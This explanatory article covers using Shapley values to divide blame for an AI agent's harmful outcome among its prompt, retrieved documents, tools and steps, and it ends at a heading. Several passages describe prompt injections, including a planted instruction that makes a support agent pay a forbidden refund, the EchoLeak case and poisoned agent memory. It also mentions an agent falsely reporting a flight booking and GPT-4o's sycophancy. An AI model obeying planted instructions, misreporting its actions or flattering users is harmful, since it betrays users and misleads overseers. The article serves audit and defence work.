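# Shapley values for attributing an AI agent's outcome to its prompts, documents and tools in post-incident audits

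## What is a Shapley value, and how can an AI agent's run be treated as a game?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in "A Value for n-Person Games" (1953), as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might split the proceeds. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the example of a 100-seat parliament where 51 votes pass a bill, with one party of 35 seats and five parties of 13. The parties enter a room one at a time, in random order, and whichever party brings the total past 50 gets all the credit. Each party's Shapley value is its chance of being that party. The large party gets the credit only when it arrives third or fourth of the six, so its value is one third. Each small party's value is two fifteenths.

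Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to AI agents. The players are the inputs to an agent's behaviour, such as its instructions, the documents it read and the tools it called. A post-incident audit divides the harm among these players.

### What happens in a run

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, sending an email or moving money. A run is one complete execution of a task, from the first prompt to the outcome. It begins with a system prompt, which the developer writes and the model receives by default at every use, and usually a request from a user. The model then works in a loop. It may fetch documents, such as help pages, old emails or search results, and their text is added to its input. It may also call a tool by writing a command. A program executes the command and returns the output to the model as text.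 *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes tool use as a defining characteristic of agents and warns that even a trusted, harmless tool can lead to an incident if someone has slipped instructions to the agent that calls it.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, defines the trace as the complete record of a run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, which may not match what the agent reports. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

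Suppose a shop's support agent pays a refund that the shop's rules forbid, and the trace contains three suspicious items. The loosely worded system prompt (P) tells the agent to keep customers satisfied and sets no limit on refunds. A retrieved document (D) contains a planted instruction to approve the payment. The order-lookup tool's misleading output (T) shows the goods as already back in the warehouse.

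Planted instructions of this kind, known as prompt injections, have worked on real products. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft addressed it. The paper's account of the causes covers software that did not filter the email, an attacker's text in the inbox, and a model that either failed to recognise the command as malicious or complied anyway. This list is useful, but it does not show how much each cause contributed, such as whether the email mattered more than the missing filter.

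Regulators have begun to ask for causes too. Companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis when they report a serious incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, adds that the analysis must describe the factors behind the model's harmful outputs, "including the inputs used". Ezell and colleagues, writing in 2025 about a draft of the Code, noted that the EU had not yet described how to do such an analysis. The Shapley value is one candidate method, at least for the part that deals with inputs.

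### Components as players

In cooperative game theory, a game is a list of players and a number for every group of them, so the players don't have to compete or want anything.

The players are the components P, D and T. A coalition is any set of these components, including the empty set and the full set, so there are eight coalitions. In an audit, the investigator leaves the components in a coalition S as they were in the incident and replaces the others with clean versions. In the refund case, the clean versions are a strictly worded prompt, the same document without the planted instruction, and an accurate tool output.

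The value function, v, assigns a number to each coalition. When Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applied the idea to landowners, peasants and traders, v(S) was the amount that coalition S could be sure of winning whatever the other players did. An audit has no winnings, so the natural choice for v(S) is the probability that the agent pays the refund when only the components in S are as they were in the original run. It has to be a probability because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. To estimate v(S), the investigator reruns the agent many times with the same coalition in place and counts how often it pays the refund.

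In the example below, v for the full set is 0.9, even though the refund happened, because v is the rate at which the refund would happen again under the same conditions. The method divides this rate rather than the single event.

The marginal contribution of a component i is the change in v when it joins a coalition S, v(S with i) − v(S). Blame is hard to assign because this change depends on which other components are in the coalition. For example, the planted instruction may have little effect with a strict prompt and a large effect with a loose one.

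The investigator chooses the players. *AgentSHAP* (2025) uses an agent's tools as the players and treats any subset of them as a coalition. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the separate rules, examples and scripts within a single agent "skill" (a reusable file of procedures). The mathematics works equally well for either list, but it can give credit or blame only to things on the list. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that handles a payment, waits for confirmation, sees none, and closes the case. The payment had gone through, but the confirmation was lost on the way. An investigator who counts only the agent's steps as players will end up blaming one of them, because the lost message is not on the list. In the refund case, the model's training and the lack of a human approval step stay the same in all eight coalitions, so neither can receive any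 share, however much it mattered.

### The formula and its axioms

Shapley described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. That translates directly into a procedure. Line the n components up in some order, add them one at a time, and note how much v changes when component i arrives. Do this for all n! orders (3! = 6 for three components) and take the average:

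share(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all joining orders of [ v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i) ]

Many orders put the same set S in front of i, and the marginal contribution is then the same each time. Collecting those orders gives the subset form, which is the version in most textbooks:

share(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, because there are |S|! ways to arrange them before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the rest after it. With three components, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty set, 1/6 for joining either other component alone, and 1/3 for joining both together.

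Shapley justified this average by writing down a few conditions that a fair division should meet and proving that only it meets them all. Serrano lists four such conditions.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Textbooks usually set v(none) to zero, but an agent might occasionally pay out a forbidden refund even with clean inputs, so in an audit the total is v(all) − v(none). The investigator must assign blame for all of this difference without counting any of it twice. Leaving part of it unassigned is a practical problem because, as Sharma remarks, people tend to read any unexplained loss as the agent's fault.

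Symmetry requires equal shares for two components that add the same amount to every coalition. If an attacker's planted sentence and an employee's careless note have identical effects on the agent, they get the same blame. Many people would reasonably object to that, because the formula includes only effects, not intent.

The null player condition gives a value of zero to a component that adds nothing to any coalition. A retrieved page about opening hours, for example, should get zero. But a component that has no effect on its own, or one whose removal from the full run changes nothing, can still get a nonzero value if it makes a difference in some other combination.

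Additivity concerns sums of games. Suppose the same run both paid a refund and leaked an address, and the investigator puts a cost on each. Adding a component's shares of the two costs must give its share of the combined cost. This is convenient for bookkeeping, but Serrano notes that additivity has the least normative content of the four conditions. Anyone who finds it arbitrary can use H. P. Young's 1985 alternative, which replaces additivity and the null player condition with the single requirement that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games should receive the same amount in both. The Shapley value is again the only solution. This may be the better justification for an auditor, because it means that blame should depend only on what a component changed.

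(Some sources list three axioms and not four. The entry by Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, follows the original, where the efficiency condition has a form strong enough to cover null players as well.)

The theorem proves that the Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies the axioms. *AgentSHAP* repeats the common claim that this makes it the only fair method, but Shapley wrote the axioms for dividing a surplus fairly among the players of a game. A document is not owed fair treatment, and the theorem does not establish whether the axioms are suitable for assigning blame.

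### The refund, worked in full

Suppose the investigator has rerun the agent under all eight coalitions and found these refund rates:

| Components left as in the incident | Probability of the refund |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| P | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 |
| T | 0 |
| P and D | 0.7 |
| P and T | 0.1 |
| D and T | 0.4 |
| P, D and T | 0.9 |

With clean inputs, the agent never issues a refund. It issues one 10% of the time with the loose prompt alone, 20% of the time with the planted instruction alone, and 70% of the time with both. The misleading tool output alone never leads to a refund.

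We then add the components in each possible order and record how much each one changes the probability. In the order P, D, T, for example, P raises the probability from 0 to 0.1, D raises it to 0.7, and T raises it to 0.9.

| Joining order | P adds | D adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, T | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| P, T, D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D, P, T | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D, T, P | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
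| T, P, D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| T, D, P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Share (sum divided by 6) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Every row adds up to 0.9, so the averages do too, which is the efficiency property. The subset form gives the same result. For P, it is 1/3 × 0.1 (joining nothing) + 1/6 × 0.5 (joining D) + 1/6 × 0.1 (joining T) + 1/3 × 0.5 (joining D and T) = 0.30.

So the planted instruction accounts for 0.50 of the 0.9, a bit more than half, the prompt for a third, and the tool output for the remaining ninth. T gets a share even though it never produces a refund alone or with P, because it raises the probability by 0.2 when D is present, and D comes before T in half of the orders.

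A simpler approach, leave-one-out, starts from the full incident, cleans up one component, and measures how far the refund rate falls. It uses four of the table's eight numbers. Cleaning up P lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.4, so P scores 0.5. Cleaning up D lowers it to 0.1, so D scores 0.8, and cleaning up T lowers it to 0.7, so T scores 0.2. The scores add up to 1.5, which is more than the 0.9 to be explained.

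The extra 0.6 arises because leave-one-out counts joint effects twice. Of the 0.9, P produces 0.1 alone and D produces 0.2 alone. P and D together add 0.4 beyond their separate effects, and D and T together add 0.2. Combining all three adds nothing beyond these amounts. Leave-one-out assigns the joint 0.4 in full to both P and D, and the joint 0.2 in full to both D and T. The Shapley value splits each joint amount equally between the components that produce it, so D gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5.

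The leave-one-out scores are still valid. D's score of 0.8 means that removing the planted instruction would have prevented most of these refunds, which is what an engineer with time for only one fix needs to know. D's Shapley share of 0.50 does not correspond to any single rerun. But the leave-one-out scores can't be used as shares of the blame, because assigning 80 points to the document, 50 to the prompt and 20 to the tool would add up to far more than the total harm.

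### When components combine or duplicate each other

The joint amounts in the refund example are cases of interaction, the part of an outcome that components produce only together or that more than one of them could produce alone. Two extreme examples, each with two components, show both kinds.

In the AND case, the harm occurs only if both components are present. For example, an agent might pay a refund only if the prompt permits refunds and a document requests one. In the OR case, either component is enough, as when two retrieved documents each carry the same planted instruction and the agent obeys whichever it reads.

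| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, use the AND case to show why a group cannot simply pay all its members their marginal contributions. Each member is essential and could claim the entire sum, but there is only one sum to pay. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several training changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination.

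The OR case is worse for an investigator who tests one thing at a time. If either document is removed, the other still triggers the refund, so both score zero and seem to have played no part. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. Repetition in the material can cause this even without an attacker who plants two documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines long visual documents that repeat a fact in several places, and finds that masking one region at a time hides a model's dependence on the fact.

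Sharma simulated payment incidents with lost, late or duplicated messages and found that in 27.8% of episodes, the effects of the separate messages did not simply add up. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, and Sharma says the rate is specific to the simulator, so it does not estimate how common interaction is in real incidents. The rate does show that interaction can be frequent even when not every episode is designed to produce it.

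Li and colleagues explain that under the Shapley value, redundant players split the value they duplicate, and complementary players get credit for the synergy they unlock. In the OR case that is a clear gain over leave-one-out, since both documents now get a share. But the last column of the table shows that the AND and OR cases need different repairs even though their shares are the same. Fixing either component is enough in the AND case, while the OR case needs both fixed. The shares alone don't show this difference, but the values of v do, so those belong in the report as well, perhaps with the minimal sufficient repair, the smallest set of components whose joint correction removes the harm. Sharma computes such a set alongside the Shapley values.

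Shares can also be negative. Suppose the tool output in the refund case had included a warning that large refunds need a supervisor's approval, and that the warning made the agent less likely to pay. The tool output's marginal contributions would be negative, and so would its share, so the other shares would add up to more than the total effect. For this reason, Sharma avoids the word "share" and writes of "signed allocations". A negative share is useful in an audit because it identifies a component that made the harm less likely, but it means the results can't be shown in a pie chart.

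Applying the method from this small example to a real audit raises two problems. First, the number of coalitions doubles with each added component, so an exact calculation for a run with twenty components requires reruns for each of more than a million coalitions. The investigator can instead estimate the shares from a sample of coalitions. Second, the formula gives equal weight to every joining order, but the components in a real run act in sequence, and some cannot act until others have. The shares may therefore depend on which orders the investigator allows.

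## How are shares computed for tools, documents and steps?

The methods below all start from Shapley's formula, but they differ in their players, in what v(S) measures, and in how they avoid running every coalition. These choices determine what a share means, and in several of the methods they were made for purposes other than audits, such as trimming an agent's toolset or paying the publishers whose pages a search engine summarises.

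### Tools

*AgentSHAP* evaluates a coalition of tools by giving the agent the same request with only those tools and comparing the new answer with the one the agent gave when it had all of them. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The coalition's value, v(S), is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 for identical answers.

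After an initial run with every tool, the algorithm removes each tool in turn, so that every tool gets at least one direct test. It then tests a fixed fraction of the remaining subsets, chosen at random, and applies the Shapley formula to all the results. With eight tools and a fraction of one half, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256. With twenty tools, the same fraction still requires more than half a million runs. A marginal contribution needs both v(S with i) and v(S), but a random half of the subsets will often include only one of the two. Neither the pseudocode nor the rest of the paper explains how the estimate makes up for the missing pairs.

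The tests are small. They use GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools. In the consistency test, the agent had three tools, and the calculation ran three times for each of nine prompts. The sets of shares had a mean cosine similarity of 0.945 between repetitions, and the tool that the question called for always had the largest share. But cosine similarity compares the proportions within two sets of shares and ignores their overall size. For one arithmetic question, the calculator's share ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. If the other two tools got nothing each time, that spread would not lower the consistency score. Three tools also have only eight subsets, and the algorithm runs up to six of them, so this is an easy test of the sampling.

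Another test removed the tool with the highest share, which lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the tool with the lowest share. This is weaker support than it looks, because the algorithm already used the same leave-one-out tests to compute the shares. The most informative test added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player and a hotel booker. The expected tool's share averaged 0.53, compared with 0.07 for an irrelevant tool, and the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts (86%). In a test with six tools across arithmetic, finance and general knowledge, the expected tool also ranked first 86% of the time.

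For an audit, the main problem is using similarity as v, because it measures how much the answer changed, not how much harm was done. "I have refunded your order" and "I have not refunded your order" differ by one word but report opposite outcomes. The answer may also misreport what the agent did, as in Anthropic's example of the flight booking that did not exist. An investigator could keep the algorithm but use the fraction of runs in which the refund goes through as v, which would require several runs per subset. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice in *SkillShapley* for the instruction steps of an agent skill, using the success rate on benchmark tasks as v.

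*AgentSHAP* also covers only a single request and answer, whereas an incident may stretch over many turns. It gives each tool one share, regardless of how often or in what order the agent called it, and doesn't give separate shares to the tool's outputs. In the refund case, the order-lookup tool was useful in general, but its output that day was wrong. Removing the tool shows what the agent does with no order data, but the investigator wants to know what it would have done with correct data.

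### Documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and adds them to a model's input. An investigator can leave out any of these documents and see what changes.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how cheaply this can be done. Their players are the ten documents that accompany a question. Their v(S) is the log-likelihood of the original answer. The model does not write a new answer for each coalition. It receives the question and the documents in S and computes how probable it finds each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the old one:

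v(S) = Σ over tokens t of log P(token t of the original answer | the tokens before it, the question, S)

This method takes one scoring pass per coalition, without randomly sampling answers, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which an outside investigator may not have.

Computing exact shares for ten documents requires evaluating all 1,024 coalitions. Nematov and colleagues compared the exact shares with estimates from 32, 64 or 100 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP was usually the best estimator. It fits the sampled values with a constant plus a fixed amount for each document present. It weights the coalitions so that the fitted amounts would equal the Shapley values if the sample contained every coalition.

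To check the shares, the researchers used brute force to find which two, three, four or five documents lower v the most when removed together. They then counted how many of these documents each method had ranked at the top. On one dataset of search questions, with a Llama model, exact shares identified 75 to 79% of them, Kernel SHAP with 64 coalitions identified 73 to 79%, and leave-one-out identified 53 to 62%. Kernel SHAP therefore lost very little accuracy while doing a sixteenth of the work. But even exact shares missed more than a fifth of the documents that mattered most together, because a share is an average over all coalitions, while the damage from removing a group depends on how its members overlap.

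A further experiment used invented facts, so that the model had to rely on the documents. In one example, two documents describe the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton, and either is enough to answer the question. This is an OR case, so the shares should be about equal. But whichever document the researchers put first got the larger share. This is probably because the model copied the first document's wording, writing "touching elbows" in one order and "the elbow-touch greeting" in the other. Since v is the likelihood of that exact answer, the document that supplied the wording gets more credit than the other, which contains the same fact.

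Credit was lopsided in the AND case too. One question asked for the salary of the most popular actor on a fictional planet. One document names the actor and the other gives the salary. Every method gave much more credit to the document with the salary, regardless of their order. That document contains nearly all the words of the answer, so v is probably high even without the other one. In an audit, the document with the smaller share could be the important one. Suppose a planted page tells an agent that a firm is the shop's new supplier, and an ordinary page lists the firm's bank account. The account number appears in the payment order, so the ordinary page could get most of the blame. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes separate shares for each output token, which would let an investigator examine the firm's name and the account number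 separately.

The odd results come from what this value function v measures. The shares satisfy the Shapley axioms for it, as they would for any other. Nematov and colleagues write that the axioms generally fail in this setting because the effects of documents do not simply add up, but they misunderstand the additivity axiom. It concerns the sum of two games and doesn't require the players' effects to add up within one game.

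#### Cheaper values for search engines

Two methods come from research on how to pay the sources of AI-written search results. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, save money by choosing a v whose Shapley values follow from simple arithmetic. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. For one key point, the value of a coalition is the best score among its members. The total value is a weighted sum over the key points:

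v(S) = Σ over key points j of w_j × (the highest support for j among the documents in S)

Suppose documents A, B and C support a point with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. All three provide at least 0.3, so they split that amount equally and get 0.1 each. Only B and C provide the next 0.2, so they get another 0.1 each, and C alone gets the last 0.4. The shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9 and match the average over all joining orders. A program only has to sort the scores and go through them once. By additivity, a document's share for the whole answer is the weighted sum of its shares for the key points.

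Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on questions with six documents each, where human annotators had marked the relevant ones. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on either. On the multi-step questions in the MuSiQue dataset, the index was 0.88, and MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens of a full Shapley calculation (the paper's general figure is under 6%). Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. All the Shapley methods did worse on a messier dataset of web passages.

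MaxShapley takes little compute because it never reruns the model without a document. It therefore measures whether a document supports the answer, even though the model might have given the same answer without it. Under the max rule, a document's marginal contribution also never grows as other documents are added. In the refund example, the loose prompt adds 0.1 alone and 0.5 once the planted instruction is present, which no set of support scores can reproduce. This may not matter much for paying publishers, but auditors need to detect harm that components cause only together.

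The full calculation regenerates the answer for each subset and has a language model grade it, but the grades can differ for answers that mean the same thing to a human reader. Patel and colleagues found two such answers with average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, also use a model's grades, but they average four for each text. Their players are eight Amazon reviews relevant to a question about a product. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarises the reviews in each subset and rates the summary from 0 to 10 for how much of the relevant information it covers. Running all 255 non-empty subsets cost about $1.30 per question.

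Cluster Shapley is a shortcut that uses embeddings to group reviews with similar meanings. It joins each group into one document, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and splits each group's value equally among its members. In an example about a wireless controller, eight reviews formed six groups, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63. Two reviews in the same group mentioned the low price and gave only general praise. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and the method gave both 0.58.

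The user decides how similar reviews must be to share a group. Over 48 questions, a fairly strict setting gave an average error of 12% with 60% of the full computation, and a very loose one gave 26% with 2%. Splitting credit equally among the eight reviews gave an average error of 158%, and splitting it by relevance to the question gave 32%.

The method assumes that documents with similar texts have similar effects. An attacker can easily break that assumption. A help page with one planted sentence is almost identical to the genuine page, so the method may group the two together and assign them the same blame.

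#### Finding planted text

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a situation closer to an audit, in which a model has produced a harmful or false output and the investigator wants to find what in a long input caused it. The players are passages of about 100 words, and v(S) is the probability of the observed output when the model is given only the passages in S.

A long document can contain nearly 200 such passages, which is too many to score one by one. TracLLM divides the text into a few large groups and computes a Shapley value for each. It keeps the K groups with the highest values (five in most of the tests), cuts each in half, scores the halves, and repeats the process until every group is a single passage. The number of model calls grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, rather than in direct proportion to it as in ordinary permutation sampling. Wang and colleagues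 prove that the search finds all the responsible passages in a pure AND or a pure OR case, as long as there are no more than K of them.

TracLLM makes two changes that improve detection but move its scores away from Shapley values. First, it averages only the largest 20% of a passage's marginal contributions, because a passage that works only in combination with others has many contributions near zero, which would lower its average. Second, it gives each passage the highest of three scores: the modified Shapley score, the leave-one-out score, and the probability of the output when that passage is the only one present. The results can rank suspect passages, but they don't add up to the total effect, so an auditor can't report them as shares of the blame.

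In the main test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in a long document and used each method to select five suspicious passages. These are the results for the MuSiQue documents with a small Llama model. Precision is the proportion of selected passages that contained planted text, and recall is the proportion of planted passages that were selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
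|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 joining orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 joining orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Leave-one-out fails because the outcome is overdetermined, so when one copy of the instruction is removed, the other four still work. Ordinary Shapley sampling succeeds if it samples enough of the orders in which passages can be added, and TracLLM does as well in about a fifth of the time. But testing each passage alone takes four seconds and is just as accurate, because each copy of the instruction works without the others.

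That test works poorly when the attack needs two passages. In one experiment, the first planted text said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea." and the second told the model to answer with that phrase. Trying each passage alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. An investigator won't know which kind of attack occurred, so it makes sense to run the four-second test first and the longer search if that finds nothing.

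Wang and colleagues also tried TracLLM on an agent that works with health records and consults a memory of 50 past experiences, three of them poisoned. For the strongest attack, the five experiences TracLLM flagged always included all three poisoned ones, and removing those five reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to zero.

### Steps

Tools and documents are inputs, so an investigator can withhold them. A step is something the agent did, and deleting it would leave a gap in the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead replaces the step with a new one sampled from the same model in the same situation.

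Shah describes a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones through a fixed mechanism that may include chance. At step k, the agent's state consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The language model samples an action from the probabilities it assigns in that state. The environment returns a result, and both become part of the next state. An outcome function then assigns the whole run a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the agent paid a forbidden refund.

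The software can resample an action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or switch to another model from a given step onward. The agent then makes every later decision anew, so the investigator again needs many reruns to estimate how often the run ends badly.

In Shah's example, a support agent receives a customer message with a planted instruction. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision, though it may look like the cause. To find the decisive step, an auditor can resample each step in turn and let the run continue, but this also resamples every later step.

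Suppose the agent decides on the refund in 70% of fresh attempts. Redrawing the order lookup then lowers the refund rate from 1 to 0.7, although the lookup was harmless, because the agent has to make the decision again afterwards. Redrawing the decision also gives 0.7, while redrawing the refund call or the confirmation leaves the rate at 1. Shah's point-of-commitment rule picks the latest step where the confidence interval for the effect of redrawing excludes zero, so here it picks the decision.

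The rule selects a single step, so it can't divide blame between two steps that cause harm only together. Shah uses the Shapley value to do this. A coalition S is a set of steps whose actions stay as they were in the incident while the model resamples the actions at all other steps, and v(S) is the resulting probability of a bad outcome. The estimator samples random orders in which steps join the coalition, pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise, and computes a confidence interval for each step's share.

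Shah tested the estimator on an artificial process with a known answer. The outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step has no influence. The true total effect is 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. The probability of a bad outcome is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both steps are redrawn, 0.3 if one keeps its bad action, and 1 if both do. Keeping a step's bad action therefore adds 0.21 if the other step is redrawn and 0.7 if the other step also keeps its bad action. Each step's exact share is the average, 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for the irrelevant step, and they summed to 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time overcounts on the same process. By the same arithmetic, it gives 0.91 for the earlier step, because the later one is redrawn too, and 0.7 for the later one.

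The test confirms that the arithmetic works, but it can't show how well the method works on a real agent. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes the method as validated on synthetic models. Shah also puts real tools with side effects out of scope, and the demonstrations use mock tools. This seriously limits its use in audits, because rerunning a refund agent against a live payment system would pay real refunds. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by simulating a retailer's back office, where they can restore any earlier state exactly and check that every tool call returns its recorded result. A company would need a similar copy of its own systems as they were at the time of the incident.

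A more basic limit is that redrawing keeps the model and the inputs the same, so a step shows an effect only if the agent might have acted differently. If a planted instruction works every time, redrawing any step leads to the same harm, and every step gets a share of zero. Canale and Soulis deliberately collected 62 failures that tend to recur. They restored each run to the point before its first irreversible action, repeated the agent's own action there, and let the agent continue. It succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. In failures like these, Shah's estimator would have almost nothing to divide among the later steps. Forcing a different action or editing the message history could still reveal the cause, and the software offers both, but the Shapley estimator relies on redraws.

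### Adding shares of different kinds

The methods used to compute shares for tools, documents and steps differ too much for an investigator to put all the shares in one list.

| Source | Players | What v(S) measures | What happens to an absent player |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSHAP* | Available tools | Similarity to the original answer | The agent can't call it |
| Nematov and colleagues | Documents | Log-likelihood of the original answer | The model doesn't see it |
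| Patel and colleagues | Documents | Best support for each key point | Its support scores don't count |
| Ye and Yoganarasimhan | Groups of reviews | A model's rating of the summary | The model doesn't see it |
| Wang and colleagues | Groups of passages | Probability of the observed output | The model doesn't see it |
| Shah | Steps | Probability of a bad outcome | The same model draws a new action |

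The shares are in different units. The calculator's 0.74 is a change in cosine similarity, the 1.83 for the most useful controller review is in points on a ten-point scale, and a step's 0.44 is a change in the probability of harm. Log-likelihoods are even harder to interpret, because raising the probability of an answer from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

Using the probability of harm as v in every calculation would solve this problem, but the effects would still overlap. Suppose an agent finds a planted document through its search tool, and the document alone causes a refund. Removing the document prevents the refund, and so does removing the search tool, because the agent then never sees the document. The document therefore gets a share of 1 in a game between documents, and the search tool gets a share of 1 in a game between tools, so the shares for a single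 refund add up to 2.

Steps and inputs overlap in the same way if the investigator replaces a bad step with a correct one, because the decision to pay and the document that prompted it then each get the full blame. Shah's redraws avoid this overlap. In the refund example from the previous section, the agent pays 90% of the time when it faces the same inputs again. The steps therefore divide only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is how much worse this run was than the agent's usual behaviour with those inputs. The prompt, the document and the tool output divide the other 0.9, which is how much worse the usual behaviour was than it would have been with clean inputs. The two totals add up to 1 because the inputs account for the rise in the probability of payment from 0 to 0.9, and the steps account for the rise from 0.9 to 1.

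For any other mix of components, the investigator has to put them all in a single game with one value function v, then decide what it means for each to be absent.

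## Does the way a component is removed change its share?

The Shapley formula needs a number for every coalition, and that number doesn't exist until the investigator decides what the agent gets in place of the absent components. In the refund case, the investigator replaced each one with a clean version. Suppose they delete the order-lookup output instead, still use clean versions of the prompt and the document, and find that the agent never pays a refund when it can't see an order. The four coalitions without the tool output (T) now have a value of 0, and the four with it keep their old values. The same arithmetic then gives different shares:

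| Component | Share when T has a clean version | Share when T is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt (P) | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Planted instruction (D) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Tool output (T) | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The incident and the total of 0.9 are unchanged, but the tool output has gone from the smallest share to the largest. Deletion does measure a real dependence, because the agent needs order data to pay anyone, rightly or wrongly. But the investigator wanted to know how much the output's misleading content mattered, and the new share combines that with the agent's need for any output at all.

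### What can stand in for a missing component

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) examines 26 methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models and finds that each is defined by how it removes an input, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. Choosing the Shapley value settles only how to summarise the results. Existing methods remove inputs in various ways, such as setting them to zero or a default value, replacing them with random draws, or blurring parts of an image. Investigators of AI agents have at least six ways to remove a component.

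| Removal rule | What takes the component's place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | Would the harm have occurred without this component? |
| Pad | Neutral filler of the same length | Did the content matter, apart from the space it took up? |
| Swap for a clean version | The same component without the suspected fault | Did the fault matter? |
| Swap the model | Another model in the same role | Did the harm depend on which model did this job? |
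| Redraw | A new action from the same model | Would the agent probably do this again? |
| Imagine the absence | An instruction to ignore the component | What does a model predict would have happened? |

Using a clean version usually comes closest to answering an audit's question, but someone has to write that version. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that choosing such a reference is difficult. In one example, the reference is an average person, so height and weight each get a share of zero for someone who is average in both. In the refund case, if the clean version is the company's standard prompt and that is just as loose as the prompt in the run, P also gets zero. If the clean version is a strict prompt, P gets a third of the total. Both shares are correct, but the first compares the run with the company's usual practice and the second with good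 practice.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't help with this choice, because it takes v as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the results can differ widely. One example is a model that outputs y² and ignores its other input, x. In the data, x is almost always 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in a few rare cases both are 5. For one of these cases the output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. If an absent input takes its value from a fixed reference case, x gets a share of zero, as it should. Another common rule averages the output over all cases that match the inputs still present. Under that rule, knowing that x is 5 is enough to predict an output of 25, so x and y get 11.25 each. The averaging rule also gave nonzero shares to the seven of ten inputs that a simple diabetes model ignored.

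An investigator could make this mistake when redrawing a missing component. Suppose they remove the planted document and ask a language model to write a plausible replacement, given the rest of the trace. If a later message from the agent mentions that the document approved the refund, the replacement will probably approve it too. The refund rate then stays high without the original document, and the agent's message gets some of the document's blame. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists an alternative that generates the missing inputs according to the causal structure of the data. In a trace, this means a replacement can depend only on what came before it. Shah's redrawn steps already work this way.

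### Four rules on the same teams

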